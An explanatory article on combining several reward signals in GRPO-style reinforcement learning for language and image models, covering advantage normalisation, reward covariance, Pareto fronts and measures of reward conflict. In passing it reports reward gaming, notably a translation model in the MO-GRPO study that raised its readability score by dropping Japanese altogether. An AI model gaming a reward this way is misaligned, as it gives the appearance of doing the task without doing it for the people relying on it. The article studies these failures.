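# Combining reward signals when training language and image models: when they reinforce each other and when they conflict

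## The reward signals and how a model learns from them

Multi-reward reinforcement learning trains a language model or an image generator on several scores at once. A developer might score a maths solution for its final answer, the soundness of its steps, its layout and its length, then merge the four scores into one training signal. A change that raises one score may raise or lower the others.

Reinforcement learning starts after a model has learned to write text or draw pictures from a large collection of examples. The model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and produces a group of responses. A program or a second model gives each response a number, called the reward. Training then updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. Researchers call the model being trained the policy,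 because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and they call each sampled response a rollout. A language model's rollouts for the same prompt differ because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each at random from its predicted probabilities.

The training method behind ChatGPT took its reward from a neural network that had learned to predict human preferences. A newer version of the method replaces that network with a deterministic checker, such as a unit test, an answer verifier or a theorem prover, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model using only rewards for correct answers and correct layout, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

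### Five rewards for one solution

Suppose a model is asked to simplify 16/64, and one rollout cancels the 6 in each number and answers 1/4. The method is invalid, but it happens to give the right answer for this fraction. Five kinds of reward score this solution differently (the process and reward-model scores below are invented).

An outcome reward scores only the final result. Here the verifier is a program that compares the answer with a known one, and it gives the solution a reward of 1. For code, the verifier is usually a set of tests, and *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used the share of tests a program passed as the reward. According to *VeriGate* (2026), an outcome reward is reliable and hard to game as long as the verifier is sound, but it is sparse and doesn't show which steps helped. The false cancellation therefore gets the same reward as a proper simplification would.

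A process reward scores the intermediate steps, usually with a neural network trained for this, called a process reward model. The step noting that both numbers contain a 6 is true and might get 0.9, while the step that cancels the 6s is invalid and might get 0.1, giving an average of 0.5. This feedback is much more detailed, but the learned model that provides it can be biased or badly calibrated. It is also open to reward hacking, which means raising a reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

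A format reward checks the structure of the response. DeepSeek-AI required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of markers so that a program could separate it from the answer. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for part of an open-source training library, gives a sample function that returns 1 if the whole response matches the required pattern and 0 otherwise. With its markers in place, the solution would score 1 even if its answer were 1/5.

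A length penalty is any term that rewards shorter responses or penalizes longer ones. For maths, Liu and colleagues used a simple rule that gives 1 if the response stays within 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 40 tokens, which better suits such a small problem, the cancellation still fits and scores 1.

Lastly, a learned reward model is a neural network trained to predict human preference or quality. DeepSeek-AI built one for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the company kept only the pairs with a clear margin. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the network would not learn to favour long ones. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labelled "safe" or "unsafe". A learned reward model might give the cancellation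 0.6 because the answer is tidy but the argument is dubious. That score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses.

### From scores to an update

The comparison is the job of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of the group as the yardstick. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the rollout's advantage is

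$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Suppose the policy tries 16/64 four times. One rollout cancels the sixes and gets 1/4. Another writes out the factors, divides top and bottom by 16 and also gets 1/4. A third divides by 8 but slips and answers 2/9, and the last stops at 4/16, which the verifier rejects because it is not in simplest form. The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation 0.58, so the two correct rollouts get an advantage of +0.87 and the two wrong ones −0.87. (This uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. Dividing by $G$ would give +1 and −1.)

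If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the formula gives each an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The formula also removes the overall size of the gaps between rewards. Four responses with scores of 0.71, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.70 get exactly the advantages just computed, although a reward model may have no real grounds for telling them apart. Some later variants skip the division by the standard deviation, partly because dividing distorts the weight of easy and hard questions. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts per question, *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, and Hugging Face's default is 8.

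With an outcome reward, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, object that this updates flawed steps and filler words as strongly as valid inferences. Process rewards can give different steps different advantages. In *DeepSeekMath*, the step scores are normalised across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

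The algorithm then computes a ratio for each token, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Training tries to increase this ratio multiplied by the advantage, so tokens in good rollouts become more likely and tokens in bad ones less likely. Clipping is meant to keep one batch of rollouts from changing the policy too much. At Hugging Face's default setting of 0.2, a token in a good rollout brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and a token in a bad rollout brings none once it has fallen to 0.8 times its earlier probability. Clipping has no effect if each batch is used for only one update, because the ratio is then still 1. Developers disagree widely about how tight the limit should be. The first training stage in *DeepSeek-R1* used 10, on the grounds that a low limit cuts off the signal from too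 many tokens.

Many versions also include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, often a frozen copy of the starting policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model being trained and the reference model measures this drift. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* 0.001, and Hugging Face now leaves it out by default. The original GRPO formula also averages over the tokens of each rollout. According to Hugging Face, this favours short responses among the good ones and long responses among the bad ones, so the algorithm can affect response length even without a length penalty.

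### How an image generator becomes a policy

Most recent image generators use flow matching. During ordinary training, a developer blends a real image $x_0$ with random noise $x_1$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and a network learns to predict the direction from the image to the noise, $v = x_1 - x_0$. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted direction in small steps until $t$ reaches zero.

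GRPO cannot use this procedure as it stands. The steps are deterministic: once the starting noise is fixed, so is the picture, and a step without chance in it has no useful probability from which to form a ratio. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding fresh noise at every step. With a step of size $h$, the next state of the picture is

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_t - h\,v - h\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{n} + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon$$

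Here $\epsilon$ is the fresh random noise, $\sigma_t$ sets its strength, and $\hat{n} = x_t + (1-t)v$ is the network's estimate of the original noise. The term with $\hat{n}$ removes slightly more of the old noise to offset the new, so the distribution of pictures at each stage stays the same. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, so its probability is easy to compute. A half-finished picture corresponds closely to a half-written response in a language model, and the next denoising step corresponds to the next token.

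Liu and colleagues found that too little noise slowed learning because the pictures in each group varied less, and that far too much ruined the pictures and brought the reward to zero. They used groups of 24 images and only 10 steps per image in training, compared with 40 in normal use. The pictures were rougher but still good enough to rank, and training ran more than four times faster. The reward comes once, for the finished image, and every step gets the same advantage, as every token does in a language model. This ignores differences between the steps. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, point out that early steps fix the overall composition while late ones refine detail. They count more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025. Some, such as *Neighbor GRPO* (2025), avoid the conversion to random steps.

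The scorers for finished images come in a few common types:

- Preference models predict which picture people would choose. PickScore learned from human comparisons of images made from the same prompt, and its single score covers both visual quality and fit to the prompt. ImageReward, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward do similar work.
- The aesthetic score predicts how attractive people would find the image, without reference to the prompt.
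- Text-image match, usually computed with the model CLIP, measures how close the image is to the wording of the prompt.
- Object-count checks run an object detector on the image. The reward in *Flow-GRPO* is 1 minus the relative error, so three giraffes where the prompt asked for four score 0.75.
- Text-rendering checks read the lettering in the image and count the character edits needed to correct it. One wrong letter in a six-letter sign scores 0.83.

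Object counts and lettering have right answers, so they can be checked much as a verifier checks mathematics. The preference and aesthetic scorers are learned reward models and share the weaknesses of other such models. Most rate one image at a time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed in *Pref-GRPO* that these scorers often give similar images nearly identical scores, and that the GRPO formula then turns the small differences into large advantages. They instead had a model compare the images in pairs and used each image's share of wins as its reward.

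### The weighted sum

No single scorer covers everything a developer wants, so the usual practice is to run several and add the results:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

The weights $w$ specify how much each reward should count, and GRPO treats the total as a single reward. *GDPO* (Liu and colleagues) describes this as the standard approach but disputes that it works well. Hugging Face's library also does this by default, with every weight set to 1. DeepSeek-AI summed its accuracy and format rewards with equal weight, and in a later stage added the learned models for helpfulness and safety on general prompts.

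The four attempts at 16/64 show how much added terms can differ in usefulness. Suppose all four have the right format, their average process scores are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, and only the cancellation and the unfinished answer stay under 40 tokens. With equal weights, the advantages are as follows.

| Rollout | Outcome alone | Outcome + format | Outcome + process | Outcome + length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
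| Cancels the sixes, 1/4 | +0.87 | +0.87 | +0.39 | +1.22 |
| Divides by 16, 1/4 | +0.87 | +0.87 | +1.16 | 0 |
| Slips, 2/9 | −0.87 | −0.87 | −1.16 | −1.22 |
| Stops at 4/16 | −0.87 | −0.87 | −0.39 | 0 |

The format reward has no effect here because every rollout already earns it. The process reward helps by moving the sound solution ahead of the false one. The length penalty does harm because it leaves the only solution that is both correct and properly argued with no encouragement, while the bogus shortcut gets the most. The type of reward doesn't determine these effects. If the sound solution had been the short one, the length penalty would have favoured it.

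Rewards can also conflict in full-scale training. DeepSeek-AI's model tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning, so the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance fell slightly. DeepSeek-AI kept the reward anyway. A developer therefore needs to know whether each reward in the sum raises the others, lowers them or has no effect, and how large any effect is.

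## What makes two rewards reinforce or conflict, and how to measure it

Whether two rewards reinforce each other or conflict depends on the policy as well as on the rewards. At a given policy, two rewards reinforce each other if a small update that raises the average of one also raises the average of the other. They conflict if that update lowers the other, and are independent if it leaves the other unchanged.

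Engineers who optimise designs for several objectives at once have long used this division. Purshouse and Fleming (2003), in *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, call it harmony when a change to a solution improves both objectives, and conflict when it improves one and worsens the other. They note that both can occur between the same two objectives in a single problem. *Identifying Correlations in Understanding and Solving Many-Objective Optimisation Problems*, a review by Chugh, Gaspar-Cunha and colleagues, also covers their category of independence and gives a test that compares pairs of solutions. A pair is evidence of harmony if one solution is better on both objectives, and of conflict if each is better on one.

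The four attempts at 16/64 contain both kinds of pair. The rewards for correctness and brevity are in harmony on the false cancellation, which is correct and short, and the slip to 2/9, which is neither. They conflict on the other two attempts, because the sound solution is correct but long and the unfinished one is wrong but short. Predicting whether training for correctness will shorten the responses requires weighing the harmonious pairs against the conflicting ones.

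### The covariance rule

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to a prompt, and let $r_1(y)$ and $r_2(y)$ be its two rewards. A simple model of training on $r_1$ is the exponential tilt

$$\pi_\eta(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta r_1(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,e^{\eta r_1(y')}}$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the training and $\eta = 0$ gives back the original policy. The choice of formula isn't arbitrary. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a proof that the tilted policy is the unique maximum of the average reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the original policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would therefore end there if the model could represent any distribution.

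The average of the second reward under the tilted policy is

$$E_\eta[r_2] = \frac{\sum_y \pi(y)\,e^{\eta r_1(y)}\,r_2(y)}{\sum_y \pi(y)\,e^{\eta r_1(y)}}$$

Differentiating $e^{\eta r_1}$ with respect to $\eta$ brings down a factor of $r_1$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}E_\eta[r_2] = E_\eta[r_1 r_2] - E_\eta[r_1]\,E_\eta[r_2] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(r_1, r_2)$$

At $\eta = 0$ this is the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. Training on the first reward initially raises the second if the covariance is positive and lowers it if the covariance is negative. Covariance is symmetric, so training on the second reward would change the first at the same initial rate. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) also uses the identity at later points of the tilt, taking the covariance under the policy at each point, so whether the rewards reinforce or conflict can change during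 training.

Suppose a model has eight equally likely responses to a maths problem. Four are correct and four are short, and the two groups may overlap. Each response scores 1 or 0 for correctness and for brevity. Both rewards average 0.5, so their covariance is the share of responses that are both correct and short, minus 0.25.

| Correct and short | Correct and long | Wrong and short | Wrong and long | Covariance |
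|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −0.125 |

With three responses both correct and short, a tilt of $\eta = 0.1$ towards correctness raises the share of short responses from 50% to about 51.2%, and a tilt of 1 raises it to 61.6%. With only one such response, a tilt of 1 lowers the share to 38.4%. The rewards are the same in both cases, and only the mix of responses the model produces differs. The 16/64 group has one response for each combination of correctness and length, so correctness and brevity are independent.

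*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a tilt of any size changes the second reward by exactly the covariance of $r_2$ with $e^{\eta r_1}$, divided by the average of $e^{\eta r_1}$. When $r_1$ can only be 0 or 1, this change has the same sign as the ordinary covariance of the two rewards, however strong the tilt. With a graded reward, the signs can differ. Suppose a learned judge scores three equally likely responses 0, 1 and 2, and their true quality is 0, 1 and 0.4. The covariance is +0.13, so average quality improves at first, from 0.47 to about 0.51. Under a strong tilt, the third response gets most of the probability and average quality falls toward 0.4, below where it began.

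Sometimes the definitions of two rewards determine the sign of their covariance in advance. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained code models with separate rewards for valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors and passing every test. A program can't earn a later reward without earning the earlier ones, so the covariance between any two of these rewards can't be negative. For example, if 80% of programs compile and 30% pass every test, the covariance between those two rewards is 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06.

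*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses two rewards that depend on length in opposite ways. Its stand-in for helpfulness rises with the word count up to 150 words, while its conciseness reward goes to responses shorter than the running average. The two will conflict unless one stops varying, for example because every response is already over 150 words. The paper's harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training. A reward that nearly every response earns in full has almost no covariance with any other reward, so saturation makes it independent of the others.

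The derivation applies to one prompt at a time. For a whole training set, the relevant figure is the average of the covariances within each prompt. Pooling all the responses can give a different result. For example, easy problems tend to get short, correct answers and hard ones long, wrong answers, so correctness and brevity can look positively related across the set even if the longer attempts at each problem are more often correct.

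### From covariance to gradients

A neural network can't adjust the probability of each response separately, because its parameters $\theta$ affect many responses at once. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the average rewards, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients, the directions in parameter space in which each average rises fastest. A small step of size $\alpha$ along the first gradient changes the second average by

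$$J_2(\theta + \alpha g_1) - J_2(\theta) \approx \alpha\, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

The inner product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ replaces the covariance. It is positive when the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees. Dividing it by the product of the gradients' lengths gives the gradient cosine, which ranges from −1 to +1.

Writing the inner product out shows how it relates to the covariance:

$$g_1 \cdot g_2 = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi(y')\,[r_1(y) - \bar r_1]\,[r_2(y') - \bar r_2]\,K(y, y')$$

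Here $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ are the averages, and $K(y,y')$ is the inner product of the gradients of $\log \pi(y)$ and $\log \pi(y')$. It measures how much a step that makes $y$ more likely also makes $y'$ more likely. The covariance only multiplies the two rewards of the same response, while the inner product of the two reward gradients also includes the first reward of one response times the second reward of another, weighted by $K(y,y')$. If the model had a separate parameter for each of the eight responses above, those cross terms would cancel and the inner product would be one eighth of the covariance.

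With shared parameters, the covariance of two rewards and the inner product of their gradients can even have opposite signs. In the bottom row of the table, the covariance of correctness and brevity is negative. But suppose the model's only adjustable parameter shifts probability from the one wrong, long response to the one correct, short response. Raising this parameter improves both rewards, so the two gradients point the same way. In a real model, a habit such as setting out the problem clearly might likewise improve both. The gradients can also conflict despite a positive covariance, when the network can't make responses more correct without also making them longer.

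Gradients from different texts may share a large common component because they come from the same model. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) analyses this for training on several tasks, assuming that the gradients share a dominant direction. Under that assumption, the common component survives in supervised fine-tuning, where training raises the probability of every example, but cancels in reinforcement learning when the advantages in a group sum to zero. The same algebra applies to two rewards on one group of rollouts, so this component would not give their gradients a misleading positive cosine.

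### The Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no achievable policy dominates. A policy inside the front can still improve on every reward at once, but once it reaches the front, raising one reward means lowering another.

This is why two rewards can reinforce each other early in training and conflict later. Suppose a model is rewarded for correct answers and for short ones, and has three ways of answering a hard problem. Careful work is always long and is right 90% of the time, a quick method is always short and is right 60% of the time, and rambling is always long and always wrong. At the start, the model works carefully in 10% of its responses, uses the quick method in 30% and rambles in 60%. Its responses are correct 27% of the time and short 30% of the time, and the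 covariance of the two rewards is +0.099. Training on either reward helps the other because both reduce rambling.

Suppose the model stops rambling and splits its responses evenly between careful working and the quick method. Its responses are now correct 75% of the time and short 50% of the time, both higher than before, but the covariance has fallen to −0.075. Every mixture of these two methods lies on the front, where each increase of 10 percentage points in short responses lowers accuracy by 3 points.

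Two rewards can conflict even when the model can still improve on both. If their gradients have a cosine of −0.5, following either one lowers the other reward, but a small step midway between their directions raises both. On the Pareto front, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

With two rewards, the Pareto front is usually a curve. Purshouse and Fleming point out that with $M$ conflicting objectives it has $M-1$ dimensions, and that the number of points needed to map it grows exponentially with $M$. In practice, researchers plot the models they have trained and keep those that no other model dominates. Hu and colleagues did this for coding models of different sizes. Their 7-billion-parameter model passed every test on 24% of problems, and 51% of its eligible solutions ran faster than the reference program. The figures for their 0.5-billion-parameter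 model were 4% and 68%. Both models lie on the plotted front, but the speed figures cover only the problems that each model solved, and the small model may have solved mostly easy ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that greater accuracy requires slower code.

### Four measurements

Score correlation is the measurement that takes the least compute. A researcher samples responses from one policy, scores them with both rewards and computes how closely the two scores move together. Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rank correlations such as Spearman's and Kendall's use only the order of the scores, so they suit learned reward models with arbitrary scales. Chugh and colleagues give an example in which two objectives have a curved relationship and conflict in every pair of solutions. Kendall's correlation is −1, but Pearson's is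 only −0.91.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports Spearman correlations between rewards on responses from a model that had not yet trained on either reward. The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness was −0.652 on HH-RLHF and −0.657 on BeaverTails. The two reward models put only about 26% of response pairs in the same order. Humour and helpfulness conflicted less, with correlations of −0.351 and −0.431.

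A correlation between rewards describes only the policy that produced the responses, and it does not account for how training a network on one response changes the probability of others. It also removes scale, which affects how much training on one reward will change another. Hu and colleagues give an example with four rollouts and three rewards. Two of the rewards have a correlation of 0.98 and a covariance of 0.1707. The third varies over a much larger range. Its correlation with each of the other two is only 0.11, but its covariance with them is slightly higher, at 0.1728.

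*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate advantage for each reward and measures the conflict ratio, which is the share of rollouts that have a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. An advantage of zero counts as neutral. The ratio uses numbers that training already produces. In the eight-response example, it is 25% when the covariance is +0.125, 50% when it is zero and 75% when it is −0.125, so rewards that reinforce each other on average can still conflict on a quarter of the rollouts. Three unrelated rewards, each as likely to give a positive advantage as a negative one, would conflict on about 75% of rollouts by chance, so ratios for different numbers of rewards aren't directly comparable.

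The ratio gives a tiny disagreement the same weight as a large one, and it depends on which other responses are in the group. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, tested this dependence on tool calling, where a model must choose a software function and fill in its arguments. When they kept a set of responses fixed and enlarged the comparison group from 4 to 64, the conflict label changed for 16% of the responses with two rewards and 27% with three. Replacing the other members of a four-response group changed 9% of the labels with two rewards and 16% with three.

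A conflicting rollout isn't necessarily bad either. Of those Xu and colleagues examined, between 23% and 27% matched the structure of the correct tool call exactly, and nearly nine in ten were consistently better or worse than at least one other response in the group. They instead compare responses in pairs and measure the share of pairs in which neither dominates, leaving out pairs with identical scores. By this measure, the top row of the table has a conflict rate of 1 in 22 and the bottom row 9 in 22. The result for any one pair no longer depends on the rest of the group.

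Gradient cosine comes closer to measuring the effect on the update, because it includes the effects of shared parameters. It requires a separate gradient for each reward, which takes more computation and memory. The cosine doesn't measure the gradients' lengths, so a long gradient can dominate the sum even when both point in similar directions. It also describes only one small step on one batch. The actual step may differ, since clipping limits some changes and common optimisers rescale each parameter's update.

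The fourth method is to train on one reward and track the others without optimizing for them. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) includes two such runs as baselines, one trained only on a helpfulness model and one only on a harmlessness model. Such a run captures all the effects of training, including those that build up over many steps. This method takes the most compute, because every reward needs its own run. It can also overstate a conflict, since training on helpfulness alone may lower harmlessness even when a different update would have raised both.

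### What the measurements found

Liu and colleagues tracked the conflict ratio on two tasks. In tool calling, one reward scored the accuracy of the call and another encouraged longer reasoning, up to 512 words. Conflicts mostly occurred early and soon faded in some models, but lasted longer or peaked later in others. Adding a format reward raised the ratio early in training, as one would expect from chance alone.

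The conflict may have faded because the length reward saturated, not because accuracy and long reasoning came to agree. By the end of training, almost every response earned the full length reward. When all the rollouts in a group earn it, their length advantages are zero and can't conflict with their accuracy advantages. This would lower the ratio even if the two rewards had never reinforced each other.

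For helpfulness and safety, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found conflicts throughout training, which they attribute to a lasting tension between the two aims. The ratio was generally higher with eight rollouts per prompt than with four. Yet the average helpfulness and harmlessness scores tended to rise together.

In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured gradient cosines for the same two aims over 100 training steps. They compared adding the gradients, rebalancing gradients that agree, and their full method, which also removes the opposing parts of gradients that conflict.

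| Update | Cosine, steps 1–33 | Steps 34–66 | Steps 67–100 | Conflicting updates, steps 67–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients added | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.523 | 0% |
| Rebalancing only | 0.661 | 0.576 | 0.398 | 12.5% |
| Full ORPG | 0.661 | 0.584 | 0.265 | 19.1% |

The cosines were clearly positive for most of training, and no version had a conflicting update in the first 66 steps. On this measure, helpfulness and safety mostly reinforced each other.

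The two studies both trained on prompts from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and took their helpfulness and safety scorers from the same developer, Artessay. But they used different policies, and neither reports both measures for the same run, so any attempt to reconcile their results is partly conjecture.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two measures are calculated. If two scores follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of +0.6, about 30% of rollouts still fall above average on one and below average on the other. Liu and colleagues call the ratios they found "non-negligible", which is compatible with a positive relationship overall. A gradient adds up the effects of many rollouts, so disagreements about single responses can largely cancel and leave a direction that improves both rewards. Shared parameters may also help, if learning to write clearer and more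 considerate answers raises both scores across many prompts. Both average scores rose in *GD2PO*, which fits this account.

The strongly negative correlations in *Which Preferences to Train On?* are harder to reconcile with these results, since the covariance rule implies that tilting the policy towards helpfulness would at first have lowered harmlessness. But those correlations come from different prompts, reward models and policies. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails include many requests for dangerous help, where a full answer is harmful and a refusal is unhelpful, while most Alpaca prompts are ordinary tasks that a good answer can complete without harm.

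Reward models themselves may create some of the conflict. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found neurons in reward models that promote helpfulness and often suppress harmlessness, and others that do the reverse. Reward models trained for both aims together often did worse than those trained for one.

The late conflicts in *ORPG* seem to have arisen because the policy was approaching a Pareto front. They appeared only in the two versions that rebalanced the gradients, which also reached the highest training rewards for both helpfulness and harmlessness. With plain addition, the policy may not have improved enough to reach the trade-off. Fang and colleagues also note that the average cosine for a step can be positive while individual updates within it conflict, so the average alone would have hidden the first signs of conflict.

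## How several rewards become one training update

Each training step changes the model's parameters once, so the developer must combine several rewards into one update. They can merge the scores, the advantages computed from them, the gradients, or whole policies trained on different rewards. This choice can create or hide a conflict between rewards, because one merging rule may lower a reward that another would raise from the same rollouts.

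### Adding the scores first

With a weighted sum, GRPO adds up each rollout's rewards and then normalises the totals. *GDPO* (Liu and colleagues) shows what information this loses, using groups of two rollouts and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, their standard deviation is 0.71 and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. The model therefore learns no more from a rollout that scores higher than the other on both rewards than from one that scores higher on only one. With equal weights, a correct but long response and a wrong but short one have the same total, so GRPO treats them as equally good.

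Leaving out the division by the standard deviation solves part of the problem. The advantages become ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second, but responses with equal totals still get the same advantage. When Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, the model never learned the required format.

Because GRPO ignores the size of the gaps between totals, it can also cancel the effect of the weights. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.01, and all four rollouts for a prompt are wrong but two are short. The short ones get an advantage of +0.87, the same as if they had been correct. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect in language-model agents that earned an extra reward for predictions. Varying that reward's weight over a tenfold range did not consistently change the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

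When every reward varies, the one with the largest spread has the most influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between a single reward and the GRPO advantage in a very large group:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ and $\sigma$ is that of the total. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98. Training mostly follows the second reward, even though both have the same weight.

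With this imbalance, even a mild disagreement between the rewards can make the smaller one fall. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.3, their covariance is −1.5, and the numerator for the smaller reward is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. By the covariance rule, training on the total would then lower the smaller reward at first.

### Normalising each reward first

MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group and then adds the resulting advantages. GDPO does this too, and lets the developer weight each term:

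$$A = w_1\,\frac{r_1 - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + \dots + w_n\,\frac{r_n - \text{mean}(r_n)}{\text{std}(r_n)}$$

GDPO then normalises these sums over the whole batch of prompts, so the advantages don't grow as the developer adds rewards. Without this step, training occasionally failed.

In the two-rollout example, a response that is better on one reward now gets +0.71, and a response that is better on both gets +1.41. The small weight on brevity also remains in effect, so the advantages in the group of four wrong answers are ±0.0087 before the batch step.

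Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 now each have a correlation of 0.71 with the merged advantage. If the rewards have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, each one's correlation with the merged advantage is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which is never negative. At $\rho = -0.3$ it is 0.59, so the reward with the smaller standard deviation would initially rise instead of falling.

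Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, a small Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. In one example, it only simplified the English sentence and scored 0.99 for readability. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, which had supplied neither reward, judged GRPO's translations better than the untrained model's in 35.6% of cases and MO-GRPO's better in 68.8%.

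Normalising each reward separately can't restore every distinction that is lost when rewards are summed. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero and provide no training signal. They write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, but this is true only of each reward separately. The first reward's advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second's are the same numbers with opposite signs, so they cancel if the rewards have equal weights but not if the weights differ.

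### Nearly saturated rewards

Normalising each reward separately has a cost when nearly every rollout already earns one of them. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the advantage of a failure in a group with $G$ passes and $k$ failures:

$$A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{G\,(G+k-1)}{k\,(G+k)}}$$

When 15 of 16 rollouts pass, the failure gets an advantage of −3.75 and each pass gets +0.25. (The failure would get −3.87 if the standard deviation were calculated by dividing by 16 rather than 15.) When half of the rollouts earn the reward, the advantages are only ±0.97.

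Suppose eight of the 16 rollouts are correct, and the only rollout with the wrong format is one of the correct ones. The table shows the advantages under three rules, before any batch normalisation.

| Rollouts | Sum, then normalise | Normalise, then sum | Normalise, weight by headroom, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 correct, right format | +1.10 | +1.22 | +0.50 |
| 1 correct, wrong format | −0.85 | −2.78 | +0.25 |
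| 8 wrong, right format | −0.85 | −0.72 | −0.47 |

GRPO discourages the misformatted correct answer as much as it discourages the wrong answers. Separate normalisation discourages it almost four times as much as the wrong answers. The format reward outweighs correctness on this rollout even though the model already gets the format right 94% of the time.

This happens because the squared advantages on a pass-or-fail reward have the same sum however many rollouts pass, as long as some pass and some fail, as *TRiMS* (2026) points out. A reward with one failure in the group therefore has as much total influence as one that splits the group in half. The reward with one failure also gives a less reliable signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the random error of a prompt's gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

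*TRiMS* addresses this by still subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This works when other prompts still produce a mixture of passes and failures. It would make the problem worse for a reward that is nearly saturated on every prompt. If only one rollout in 160 fails across the batch, the batch standard deviation is about 0.08, and the failure's advantage grows to about −12.

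Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead reduce a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. If $s_k$ is the average of reward $k$ over the batch, on a scale from 0 to 1, its weight becomes

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

The last column of the table uses $\gamma = 1$ and assumes that the batch averages match those of this group. The weights are then 1/16 for format and 1/2 for correctness, and the misformatted correct answer gets a positive advantage. That advantage turns positive once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.65. On maths problems, this method scored higher than GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on a single training run. Its weakness is that a reward that can't rise any further in practice, perhaps because its scorer makes mistakes, keeps a large weight, since the method measures distance from the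 nominal maximum.

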